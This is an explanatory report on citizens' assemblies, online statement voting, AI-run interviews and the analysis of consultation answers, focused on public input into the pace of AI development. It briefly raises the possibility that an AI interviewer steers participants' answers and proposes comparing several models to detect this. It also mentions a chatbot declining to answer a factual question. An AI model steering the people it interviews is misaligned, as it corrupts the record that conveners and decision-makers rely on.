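The stronger evidence of deference is how members treated the speakers. A member from central Africa said that they would accept answers only from the experts or the facilitator. Most experts appeared in recorded videos, which suited people with poor connections but meant that members could not ask them questions. When one member asked why a speaker from the Cook Islands had talked only about women artisans, nobody in the group could answer, and the discussion stopped there.

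Before an assembly on the pace of AI first meets, a committee could remove the most important disagreement by setting a five-year horizon or limiting discussion to measures that companies might accept. Either choice would exclude the option of never building superhuman systems. Organisers could reduce this risk by giving supporters and opponents of a slowdown an equal say in choosing speakers, and by letting members call witnesses. Some citizens' juries also teach members how to question experts before the evidence begins, and the evaluators recommend this training for future global assemblies.

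Members were also reluctant to disagree with one another. One person from Southeast Asia wanted to talk about a Chinese-owned coal plant on the island where they lived but said nothing to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. Groups endorsed the recommendation on ecocide without closely examining how it would work, and members chose the most ambitious path for climate policy with little discussion of what it would cost. If American and Chinese members of an assembly on AI were equally tactful about whether each other's governments would cheat, they might recommend a shared slowdown without discussing the main obstacle to it.

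Mellier and Wilson (2023), however, report in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* that 95 per cent of members felt that others respected what they said even when they disagreed. The share who said they very much understood other people's perspectives and concerns rose from 28 to 60 per cent. Mellier and Wilson helped to found the Assembly, and these figures do not show whether members argued with each other, though people are probably more willing to argue where they feel respected. The evaluators did observe real disagreement about how quickly to phase out coal. A private vote also helps, because someone who is too polite to object aloud can still vote against a proposal. But a vote cannot bring unspoken arguments into the discussion, so facilitators should first ask each group for the best case against its own proposal.

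Fluency in English also mattered. English was the common language, but members spoke at least 13 languages and 64 per cent needed an interpreter. Several members told Curato and colleagues that they felt intimidated because they spoke no English, and that they thought English speakers dominated the discussion. Interpreters often reduced a long story to one sentence. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed one interpreter replacing a woman's opinions with his own.

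Some facilitators adapted. In one group, an English speaker who had been following the news in English for days complained that the others had to compare the Declaration with the COP26 results on the spot, using an automatic translation. The facilitator gave everyone more time and collected the answers by WhatsApp. The evaluators also suggest putting people who share a language in the same group, and interpreting only for observers and the plenary. This would make the small groups fairer, but people who speak only Korean or Polish would mostly meet people from their own country. An assembly could use shared-language groups when members are forming their views and mixed groups when they compare them.

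### The Meta–Stanford forums

Meta's forums had many more participants and asked less of each one. According to Noema, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in the first forum Meta ran with Stanford, in 2022, meeting online in small groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two forums on generative AI followed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024) describes the October 2023 forum, which asked people in four countries what principles should guide how AI chatbots deal with users. The October 2024 forum was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta lists a sample of 887 people, though Noema reports more than 1,000.

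| Event | Subject | Participants | Where they lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly, 2021 | Climate and ecological crisis | 100 | 49 countries and territories |
| Meta forum, 2022 | Harassment in virtual reality | Nearly 6,500 | 32 countries |
| Meta forum, 2023 | Principles for AI chatbots | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States |
| Meta forum, 2024 | AI agents | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |

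The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped to design and run the 2023 forum, concluded that such events are feasible and produce informed discussion and concrete recommendations. It was judging its own work, but the participation of 6,500 people, far more than any citizens' assembly could seat, supports the claim of feasibility.

As a convener, Meta has an advantage over the UN because it can change its own products. It also chose questions about those products. Participants in 2024 discussed "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?", according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). The wording assumes that agents should provide such experiences. Neither forum on AI covered whether companies should build more capable systems or how quickly, so the results provide little evidence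 of participants' views on pace. Meta published the results partly so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them, as Broxmeyer (2024) explains in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*.

### Measuring what discussion changes

Conveners often ask participants the same questions before and after a forum and attribute any change to the discussion. The Global Assembly shows why that attribution is risky. The share of members who felt they had "a great deal of influence" in addressing the climate crisis rose by 17.6 percentage points, and the share who felt they had very little fell by 14.8 points, according to Mellier and Wilson. But members grew more pessimistic after they watched COP26, so events outside the sessions were affecting their answers too. Because the surveys covered only members, we can't tell how much of any change would have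 happened anyway.

A control group can solve much of this problem. It consists of similar people who answer both questionnaires but do not take part in the forum. Imagine that support for a three-month wait rises from 50 to 62 per cent among participants. In the same week, newspapers report that AI agents have broken into a hospital's computers, and support in the control group rises from 50 to 57 per cent. Both groups saw the news, so the analyst subtracts one change from the other:

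effect of the forum = (62 − 50) − (57 − 50) = 5 percentage points

Statisticians call this method difference in differences. Without the control group, the convener would have credited the forum with all 12 points.

The subtraction is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum. People who agree to spend hours discussing AI may follow the news more closely than people who only fill in a form, and so react more strongly to the hospital story. The best protection is to recruit everyone for the forum and then choose by lottery who attends and who joins the control group. If that is impossible, analysts can at least check whether the groups were similar at the start. For the 2023 forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) compared the demographics and attitudes of participants and controls before the discussions, and then compared how both groups'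 ratings of each proposal had changed.

Chance can also affect the results, particularly within one country. In 2023 there were 1,545 participants, about 386 per country. With a control group of the same size, the two groups' final answers in one country could differ by as much as 7 points through chance alone, compared with about 3.5 points for all four countries together. Asking the same people twice usually narrows these margins, but a 5-point effect in a single country would still be weak evidence.

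Comparing participants with even a well-chosen control group measures the effect of the whole event, including the briefing, the experts and the conversation. Hou and colleagues found that reading alone can shift people's views. To isolate the effect of the conversation, a convener needs a third group that receives the briefing and hears the experts but never meets in small groups. If its members change their minds as much as the full participants do, the convener has paid for facilitators and interpreters without changing anyone's final answer. The discussions might still be worth holding to hear the reasons people give for their views.

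None of these comparisons shows whether people changed their minds for the better. A one-sided briefing could produce a large and statistically reliable shift. The convener therefore needs to publish the briefing and the list of speakers with the results, so that others can judge what participants were responding to.

### Proposals for deliberation on AI

In 2024, three organisations published an options paper on global citizen deliberation about AI. They were Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, the Iswe Foundation, where Mellier and Wilson work, and Kiito. They recommended four steps, which Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, summarise as follows:

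- develop "institutional docking", or agreed ways for an assembly's results to reach the bodies that make decisions
- invest in deliberation on a large scale
- build infrastructure for learning
- connect the work with social movements

The first and last steps can conflict. A government is more likely to trust an assembly that no campaign controls, but campaigners may be the only people willing to press governments once the assembly has finished. The founders of the 2021 Assembly expected institutions to ignore its recommendations unless someone pressed them, and their experience in Glasgow did little to change their minds. But an assembly on the pace of AI development needs the trust of both the US and Chinese governments, so it would be safer for its organisers to stay out of campaigning and let independent groups take up the results.

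Patel and Wilson report that supporters launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in September 2024, with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, and that it adopted all four recommendations. It was to start with climate and turn to AI in early 2026. At a March 2026 online workshop described by Connected by Data, a speaker said an assembly on climate and food security had just finished its international sessions. For AI, the organisers were still collecting examples and drafting a position paper.

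That paper became the white paper on a Citizens' Track, a proposed permanent link between public deliberation and the UN Global Dialogue. The idea comes from a similar climate track that was launched at the COP30 conference in 2025 and runs alongside the yearly UN negotiations. For AI, local groups would hold community assemblies using good shared evidence, and larger deliberations would bring together people from different countries. In the white paper, Davies, Field Reid and colleagues call on the UN and the hosts of AI summits to create "docking points", where officials would hear and consider the results.

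The Global Assembly tried community assemblies in 2021. Anyone could hold one, using a free toolkit and the same learning materials as the Assembly's 100 members. Mellier and Wilson say more than 400 organisations registered and 1,300 people took part, in at least 41 countries. They treat this as evidence of demand, but it averages about three people per registered organisation, so many organisations probably never held a sizeable meeting. They acknowledge that organisers needed more support and that the Assembly lacked a good way to collect and analyse the groups' conclusions. A shared record form and a short set of common questions would make those conclusions easier to collect and analyse, as they would in regional rounds.

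Some people at the March workshop thought that the word "citizen" excludes immigrants and refugees. Others warned that technical language puts people off and that, without payment, the track would attract those who already have the time, money and interest. They also disagreed about size, and some suspected that the wish to "scale" participation copies the habits of technology companies. Community assemblies partly address the concern about language, because a local organiser can begin with how AI affects people's work or schools. The concern about payment remains unless someone pays the participants. Because the organisers choose who comes, nobody could present the results as the opinion of a country.

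Davies, Field Reid and colleagues claim that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock". The 2021 Assembly offers little support for that. The UN Secretary-General praised it, and it had speaking slots at five events inside the conference's restricted zone, but it seems to have had no effect on the negotiations. The docking points are meant to have more influence, and whether they can will depend on what the UN agrees to before the meetings begin. By September 2026, the Citizens' Track had more than 30 supporting organisations and was holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies on AI.

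## Online voting and AI interviews with very large numbers of people

Deliberation gets more expensive as more people join, because each discussion group needs a facilitator and often an interpreter. Two newer methods avoid most of that cost and can reach thousands of people within days. In statement voting, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. In an AI interview, a language model talks to each person separately and asks follow-up questions. Both methods let the convener hear from far more people than an assembly could seat, but participants don't talk to one another, so they have less reason to reconsider their views.

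### How statement voting works

Polis, an open-source platform for statement voting, shows each participant one statement at a time. Suppose a teacher in Nairobi uses it in a consultation on the pace of AI development. She reads, "Companies should wait three months before using a new model to help build the next one", and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure". She then votes on "Delays would keep better medicines from people who need them". After a few dozen votes, she notices that nobody has mentioned languages, so she adds her own statement, "Companies should test a model in every language they sell it in", which other participants can then vote on.

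Participants cannot reply to each other, which prevents quarrels but also stops them from asking what someone meant. The software compares everyone's votes and groups people who tend to vote alike. Analysts can then see which statements divide the groups and which appeal to all of them.

Because participants write most of the statements, they can raise a subject that the convener left out and see how many others agree. Respondents to the UN's 2026 questionnaire could also bring up the pace of development, but nobody could vote on what they wrote.

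However, each statement gets relatively few votes. If 1,000 people cast 35 votes each on 280 statements, each statement gets 125 votes on average. Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. Statements submitted on the last day get far fewer votes. Conditional opinions are also hard to express. Someone who disagrees with "The United States should pause if China does" may oppose any pause or want one whatever China does.

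If anyone can vote, self-selection is as serious a problem as in other open calls, and one person with an AI agent might cast thousands of votes. Recruiting participants individually reduces both problems.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence AI, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of principles. During training, a model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and developers then train Claude towards answers of that kind. Anthropic's employees had put together the existing constitution, and the experiment tested whether members of the public could supply one instead.

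*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an online voting exercise for which a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers accepted only people with some familiarity with generative AI, because participants in a trial without that filter had submitted confused statements. They supplied 21 example statements and required people to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

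The organisers turned the statements into principles in four steps:

1. Moderators removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated or irrelevant, or that training could not put into effect. This left 275.
2. Researchers ranked these by how well both of the opinion groups that Polis had found supported them, and kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.
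3. They merged statements that said nearly the same thing.
4. They reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than bad behaviour to avoid.

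Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On a test of stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine areas, including age, disability and religion. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained the evidence, while the standard model declined to answer.

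People who compared the two models found them about equally helpful, but accounts differ on harmlessness. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 post about the experiment, reports no significant difference. Huang and colleagues report that the standard model scored 22 Elo points higher, which they call only just significant. A 22-point lead means winning about 53 comparisons in 100, so the discrepancy hardly matters in practice.

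More surprisingly, the public's model gave answers to opinion surveys that were slightly less like those of Americans in every political group than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because it had learned from participants to be impartial, and so declined to give an opinion more often. They did not directly test whether either model followed its constitution.

The main lesson for a consultation on pace is how many views the framing excluded. The organisers invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which assumes that the company will build one. Moderators removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records because they were looking for values that could guide a model's answers. That was reasonable for the experiment, but the same criteria would remove a statement that companies should stop training new models.

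Because the process sought consensus, the constitution also left out both sides of participants' disagreement about whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty. For half of the statements, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were at least 75 percentage points apart, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that public participation might overcome partisan divisions. But it is easy to agree that a chatbot should be respectful, and statements about delaying medicines or trusting rival governments would probably divide people more. A convener who reported only the points of agreement would leave out what negotiators most need to know.

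### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project now runs a regular international exercise called the Global Dialogues. Participants answer set questions, explain their answers and vote on one another's explanations. According to the project's *How the World Lives with AI*, more than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part in seven rounds in 2025.

Participants were often more worried about the economy and AI companies than about the technology itself. While 55 per cent trusted AI chatbots, only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that build them. Fifty-five per cent expected AI to make good jobs harder to find, and 28 per cent expected the opposite. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that, in a round about AI agents, nearly half of participants said AI should face stricter rules than ordinary apps, and most held the builders primarily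 accountable.

The eighth round, with 1,041 people in 64 countries, was about the wealth that AI may create. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 40 per cent of participants expected automation to take over their own jobs within a decade. The answers to two questions seemed to conflict. When the organisers asked what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent chose free public services and 10 per cent chose cash. When they asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent chose cash sent straight to people.

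The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them, and 56 per cent of participants distrusted their government. Participants may also have pictured a local clinic when answering the first question and a distant bureaucracy when answering the second. Either way, a convener who had asked only one of these questions would have been misled.

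The samples are less global than the number of countries suggests. The organisers recruited participants for the eighth round through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Of the participants, 67 per cent were under 35, and there were about 16 per country. The organisers say the round was not a nationally representative poll, though they titled their account "What the World Wants from AI Wealth". They also report that 10 per cent of Buddhist participants agreed with a statement that 74 per cent of participants in Western Asia supported. Results from groups that small can suggest a cultural difference worth investigating, but can't establish its size.

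Repeating the exercise is useful because the organisers can ask the same question before and after an event such as the announcements of November 2026. They also publish the data, so other researchers can check the conclusions.

### Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 users

In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this was the largest qualitative study ever, because the biggest earlier ones it found had about 60,000 participants.

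Company researchers chose the study's purpose and questions. Anthropic says that with this tool, Claude drafts an interview guide, the researchers finalise it, and Claude then interviews each person in their own language. Claude also does much of the analysis, and researchers check and interpret the findings. The company tested the tool on 1,250 professionals before the global study.

The interviews included three main questions:

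- "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?"
- Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision?
- Could anyone develop AI in a way that would go against that vision or the person's values?

Follow-up questions sometimes changed what people seemed to want. Many began by saying they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. A poll would have recorded only the wish for productivity. In a consultation on the pace of AI development, an interviewer could ask someone who wants AI to slow down which step to delay, for how long, and what should happen if another country refused to join in.

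Claude sorted each person's answers into one main hope and any number of concerns. Participants raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11 per cent raised none. The most common were unreliable answers (27 per cent), jobs and the economy (22 per cent) and the loss of human autonomy (22 per cent). About 15 per cent mentioned weak governance. Only 7 per cent mentioned existential risk, including uncontrollable AI and human extinction, while 12 per cent complained that AI was too restricted.

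These percentages measure what people thought to mention, not what they believe. When pollsters asked Americans directly about extinction in October 2026, a third saw a high risk. The interviews also do not measure support for a slowdown, because none of the 13 main categories of concern was about pace. For example, when one Australian asked how anyone could develop something responsibly before understanding its capabilities, Claude classified the remark under governance.

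The differences between regions were fairly modest, as the share of people who worried about jobs and the economy shows.

| Region | Interviews (approximate) | Worried about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 24.6% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 22.5% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 21.9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 18.5% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 21.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 18.2% |

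Other concerns varied more by region. Governance concerned 18 per cent of North Americans but 12 per cent of East Asians. East Asians worried more than average that AI would weaken their thinking. Surveillance and privacy concerned 17 per cent of Western Europeans and 7 per cent of East Asians. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18 per cent of participants had no concerns, compared with 8 per cent in North America.

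Anthropic suggests that people in poorer countries may see new technology as a way to get ahead, and that job losses feel remote where AI has barely entered the workplace. Its users there may also be unusually enthusiastic early adopters. The analysis itself could also understate worry among speakers of some languages, if Claude is worse at noticing mild or indirect concerns in those languages.

### Who is missing from a sample of users

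Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes before concerns may have made people dwell on the positive, and that it interviewed active users who had already found Claude worth using. The study therefore missed people who have no internet access, use another company's chatbot, tried AI and gave up, or refuse to use it on principle. It also missed nearly everyone in mainland China, where Anthropic did not offer Claude. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15 per cent of the world's people but supplied about 2.5 per cent of the interviews.

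As with an open call, adding participants would not correct this. The Next Web still headlined its article about the study *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*.

Another of the company's studies indicates the likely bias. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, including people who did not use AI (Anthropic, 2026). Some 70 per cent of those who never used it worried about job losses, compared with 54 per cent of those who used it at work every day. The heaviest users, about 6 per cent of the population, were also much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. A consultation that recruited people through a chatbot would therefore probably understate support for a slowdown.

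The bias depends on the question, though. The heaviest users were about as likely as other Americans to want the government involved in AI (74 per cent against 71 per cent). In the whole sample, 27 per cent put slowing AI for safety among their top three measures, well below the two-thirds who supported a pause in other polls. But respondents in those polls judged a pause by itself, while respondents here chose between slowing AI and alternatives such as making companies legally liable for harm.

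A convener could also ask a separately recruited sample of non-users the same interview questions, by telephone or in person where necessary, and publish the two sets of results side by side. This would cost much more per person, but interviewing a few thousand non-users would add more information than interviewing another 80,000 users.

### When AI companies consult the public about AI

A company that asks whether AI should slow down has a financial interest in the answer, but that interest doesn't always favour speed. Anthropic has called for rules on frontier AI, so it might welcome evidence that the public wants them, especially if the rules would also bind its rivals. Its survey report ends by describing the company's policy proposals. Results that favour caution therefore need as much scrutiny as results that don't.

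Companies can nevertheless reach people governments can't. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in Noema that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026 and that Google and Meta reported similar numbers for their assistants. No government or international body has ever been in direct, two-way contact with so many people. She argues that if the world needs answers within months, these platforms are the only plausible way to get them.

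Landemore accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy, because users are not a fair sample of humanity. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept the documents and corrected the exclusion. She similarly wants slower human deliberation to revise the results of the quick AI-run consultation. The comparison is weaker for decisions about the pace of AI development, because a hasty consultation could help to justify releasing a dangerous model, and there might be no opportunity to correct that mistake.

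The ability to reach so many people also gives a company control over the question and the record. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) objects that unelected private firms decide which voices to bring forward, how to frame trade-offs and what information counts as relevant. He compares this to privatising the machinery of elections. Meta's forums on AI and Anthropic's vote on chatbot rules support his concern about framing, since neither company asked whether it should build more slowly.

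Companies do publish unwelcome results. Only 15 per cent of Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. Publishing this figure counts in the company's favour, but outsiders cannot see which questions it considered and dropped.

It is also unclear how much companies will act on the answers. In 2023 OpenAI started a programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which funded 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes for consulting the public. OpenAI names the Collective Intelligence Project as a collaborator, and later invited it back to discuss the Global Dialogues at a public event. Landemore, who advised the programme, says the programme never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. She makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which published a new constitution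 for Claude in January 2026 after consulting the model and a few outside experts, but not its users. Rose, who ran public consultations at Meta, recalls that companies and governments often treated the early projects as "nice to have" and kept them separate from their main decisions.

The most promising safeguard is for a company to show the invitation to its users while the UN, or another convener without a product to sell, writes the questions and the interview guide. Something similar has happened on a small scale. Before a November 2025 forum with 503 people in the United States and India, academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, according to Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies. But checking a company's text is a weaker safeguard than writing the questions, because a reviewer may correct a sentence without noticing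 that a whole subject is missing.

Outside partners also need to be independent. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the 2023 vote and has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. Saffron Huang, who helped lead that vote for the Project, later led the 81,000 interviews for Anthropic. Such moves are normal in a new field and do not suggest that anyone distorted the results, but a convener would do well to include reviewers who have never worked with the companies.

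Publishing the data would let others repeat the analysis. Collective Constitutional AI and the Global Dialogues both published their data, which is fairly easy with short statements and votes. But a long interview can identify someone even without a name, if it mentions a rare illness, an occupation and a small town. In a separate pilot with usage data, Anthropic kept the raw conversations on its servers and gave outside researchers only aggregated results. This protects privacy, but the researchers have to trust the company's processing. An independent archive could hold the interviews instead and let approved researchers from several countries read them under supervision. Weinberg adds that participants should be able to see how the software classified their answers, and to flag mistakes.

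Finally, a convener could use models from several companies. If it assigned each participant at random to one of four AI interviewers, the four groups should give similar answers, and a large difference would suggest that at least one interviewer was steering people. Landemore suggests also having several models discuss the results, so that people can examine where the models disagree. But she cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that 25 leading models often held more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. If all four interviewers share a bias, comparing their groups will not reveal it, so human interviewers should question a fifth group.

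## Turning thousands of answers into one report

Analysts have to condense the answers to a consultation, because a diplomat preparing a negotiating position will not read 80,000 interviews, or even the 1,532 written submissions that the UN received in 2026. This work is called synthesis. The analysts clean the answers, sort them into themes, count them, compare regions and draft a report, which they ideally then show to participants. They discard something at nearly every step, and a reader of the finished report can rarely tell what.

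### Cleaning out duplicates, campaigns and fakes

Exact duplicates are easy to deal with. If someone presses "send" twice, or an organisation uploads its paper in two formats, analysts keep one copy.

Organised campaigns are harder to handle because many different people send the same letter. Suppose 10,000 people answer a question about the pace of AI development in their own words, and 3,000 of them want a slowdown. A campaign group then persuades another 6,000 people to send its standard letter asking for one. If analysts discard the letters as duplicates, support is 30 per cent and the report leaves out 6,000 real people. If they count every letter, support is 56 per cent, largely because one group mobilised its supporters. As in any open call, neither figure estimates public opinion. It makes more sense to report the letters separately, with the number of senders, the name of the group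 that wrote the text and anything senders added in their own words.

When Britain's Department for Work and Pensions consulted on reforms to disability benefits in 2025, it kept campaign answers separate from the rest. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) analyses the answers that came through a campaign website on their own.

Analysts usually find campaign letters by searching for repeated wording. Language models make this search less useful, because a campaigner can ask one for 6,000 letters that make the same argument in different words. Even reliable software for detecting AI-written text would not solve the problem, because many honest participants write with a chatbot's help, especially in a second or third language. The convener needs to know whether a real person holds the view and has sent it only once.

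The convener can estimate how many answers are fake by contacting a random sample of respondents and asking whether they sent the answer. If 30 out of 200 say they did not, roughly 15 per cent of the answers are probably fake, and the report can include that estimate. The convener can also ask everyone to confirm a telephone number or email address, and look for bursts of answers that make the same points in the same order. These checks put off people who fear their own government, so they should have another route, such as a local host who can vouch that they exist.

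Cleaning the answers can change a consultation more than any later step. In the 2023 vote on rules for Anthropic's chatbot, moderators removed about three-quarters of the statements participants wrote. The convener should therefore publish its removal rules and the number of answers removed under each.

### Sorting answers into themes

Most written answers don't fit a tick-box. A teacher in Nairobi might write, "Companies should wait until someone has tested the model in Swahili, but not for a year, because my pupils need it." To count answers like this, analysts label each one with the ideas it contains, a method called thematic coding.

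The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how researchers normally do this. They read a sample of answers (the department's guidance suggests 100 to 200) and attach short labels to meaningful passages. They then group the labels into themes and write a codebook that lists and defines each theme. Coders read the remaining answers and tick every theme that appears in each one. The teacher's answer might get three ticks, for a wait before release, testing in local languages and the harm delay does to education. A codebook with a single theme called "supports a slowdown" would lose most of what she wrote.

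If analysts build the codebook from the first 200 answers to arrive, its themes will reflect whoever answered first. In an international consultation, the sample they use should include answers from every region, because they can't count a theme that the codebook leaves out.

### Checking that two coders agree

Coders often disagree about what an answer means. In double coding, two people code the same answers without seeing each other's work, and the convener measures how closely their codes match.

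Suppose both read the same 200 answers, looking for support for international inspection. One coder finds it in 40 answers and the other in 50, and 30 answers are on both lists. They also agree that 140 answers do not mention it. They therefore agree on 170 answers out of 200, or 85 per cent, which sounds impressive. But most answers say nothing about inspection, so two careless coders would agree on many of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

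kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders had ticked at random but at the same rates, both would have ticked 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 per cent of the answers and both would have left 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 per cent blank. Chance agreement is therefore 65 per cent, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Department for Transport cites one scale on which "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61 and a stricter one on which even "moderate" agreement starts at 0.60, so these coders should discuss the 30 answers on which they differed, tighten the definition and try again. Perhaps one of them counted "regulators should visit the companies" as international inspection and the other did not.

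The department points out that kappa tends to be low for uncommon themes, and that it assumes coders guess when they are unsure, which professionals seldom do. But raw agreement can be even more misleading. If two coders each find a theme in 10 of 1,000 answers, but have only five of those answers in common, raw agreement is 99 per cent while kappa is about 0.5. A convener should publish both figures, particularly for a theme such as human extinction that few people may raise unprompted.

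If one team codes the African answers and another codes the European ones, an apparent difference between the continents may only reflect how the two teams code. To detect this, every team can code the same 100 answers. Someone should also code a few answers from each region in the original language, to see whether translation changed the themes.

### Language models as coders

The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. It has built two tools that do much of the work of coding answers by theme. Consult, from a government unit called the Incubator for AI, groups the answers to each question by topic and proposes a list of themes. Officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then matches every answer to the approved themes.

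The Department for Transport developed its tool, CAT, with the Alan Turing Institute. CAT runs a language model several times over the same answers, in a different random order each time, and merges the resulting lists of themes. People check the merged list against a random sample of answers. Several models then label each answer with themes, and a theme counts only if most of them assign it.

Testers usually report an F1 score, which falls both when a tool misses a theme and when it adds a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer finds two themes in an answer, and the tool finds one of them and nothing else. Everything that the tool found is right, so its precision is 1. It found half of what was there, so its recall is 0.5. The score combines the two:

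F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67

French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives results for a review of the water industry. In the largest test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers from the benefits consultation.

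| Test | F1, tool against people | F1, people against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | – |
| Consult, water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups of reviewers) | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| CAT, people coded separately | 0.75 | – |
| CAT, people corrected the tool's coding | 0.93 | – |

On these figures, Consult matched the reviewers better than they matched each other. The comparison flatters the tool in the benefits test, however. Reviewers saw Consult's coding on the screen and changed whatever they thought was wrong, taking a median of 19 seconds per answer. People in that position tend to accept what is already there. The results for CAT suggest how much this can matter, since its score was 0.93 when people corrected its work and 0.75 when they coded from scratch. (The two tests used different questions, so anchoring may not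 explain the whole gap.)

The two scores for disability benefits also come from different phases of the test, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between those phases. For the campaign's answers, Incubator for AI reported all three comparisons from the same phase. In that phase, the tool scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer per answer, the tool's score rose to 0.86. The rise probably reflects changes in the themes or the reviewing more than any change in the tool.

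One of the government's claims about the water review deserves even more caution. Consult agreed with "one or both" groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to match at least one of two groups than to match one particular group.

A tool that makes mistakes on individual answers can still rank themes fairly accurately. In the benefits test, the reviewers' corrections moved each common theme by half a place in the rankings on average, and only four of 140 moved more than two places. That is accurate enough to tell a minister which concerns were most common.

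Finding the themes seems to be the weaker step. Without human help, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, and only 57 per cent on one question. Half of the themes it proposed matched none of theirs, although some of these may have been real ideas that people had missed. The Department for Transport sensibly concludes that people should spend more time reviewing the themes and interpreting the results than correcting individual ticks.

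A sample can easily miss rare ideas, though. If one answer in 1,000 contains an idea, a random sample of 200 has an 18 per cent chance of including it. CAT therefore keeps a separate list of points that few people raise but that matter for policy. In its live trials, reviewers ended up with 749 of these points and 480 main themes. In a consultation on pace, one engineer's explanation of how a company could evade a waiting period may be more useful than another 1,000 calls for a slowdown.

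Errors could also affect some groups more than others. Neither British team found this, and Consult performed almost equally well on answers from people with and without disabilities. But the Department for Transport cites a 2025 study by Ashwin and colleagues in which models' coding errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed, though in no consistent direction. The British tests also presumably involved answers almost entirely in English. A convener who collects answers in 70 languages can't assume that the results apply to other languages, and would have to repeat the test in at least a few of those 70.

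The UK government plans to use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, although they will still check the themes and how the tool sorted the answers. In the water review, analysts used the tool but also read stakeholders' submissions in detail. This makes sense because these submissions are often long and technical, but it means that customers, unlike water companies, could not count on a person reading their answers. A convener of an AI consultation could reduce this inequality by having people read a random sample of answers from individuals just as closely.

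### Counting across regions

After coding, or after a vote on statements, the simplest way to rank ideas is to add up everyone who supports each one. In an international consultation, this lets the region that sent the most answers determine the ranking. Polis, the platform for statement voting, uses a different rule, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains. For each group of participants, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement. It then multiplies these estimates together:

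score = (agree₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agree₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

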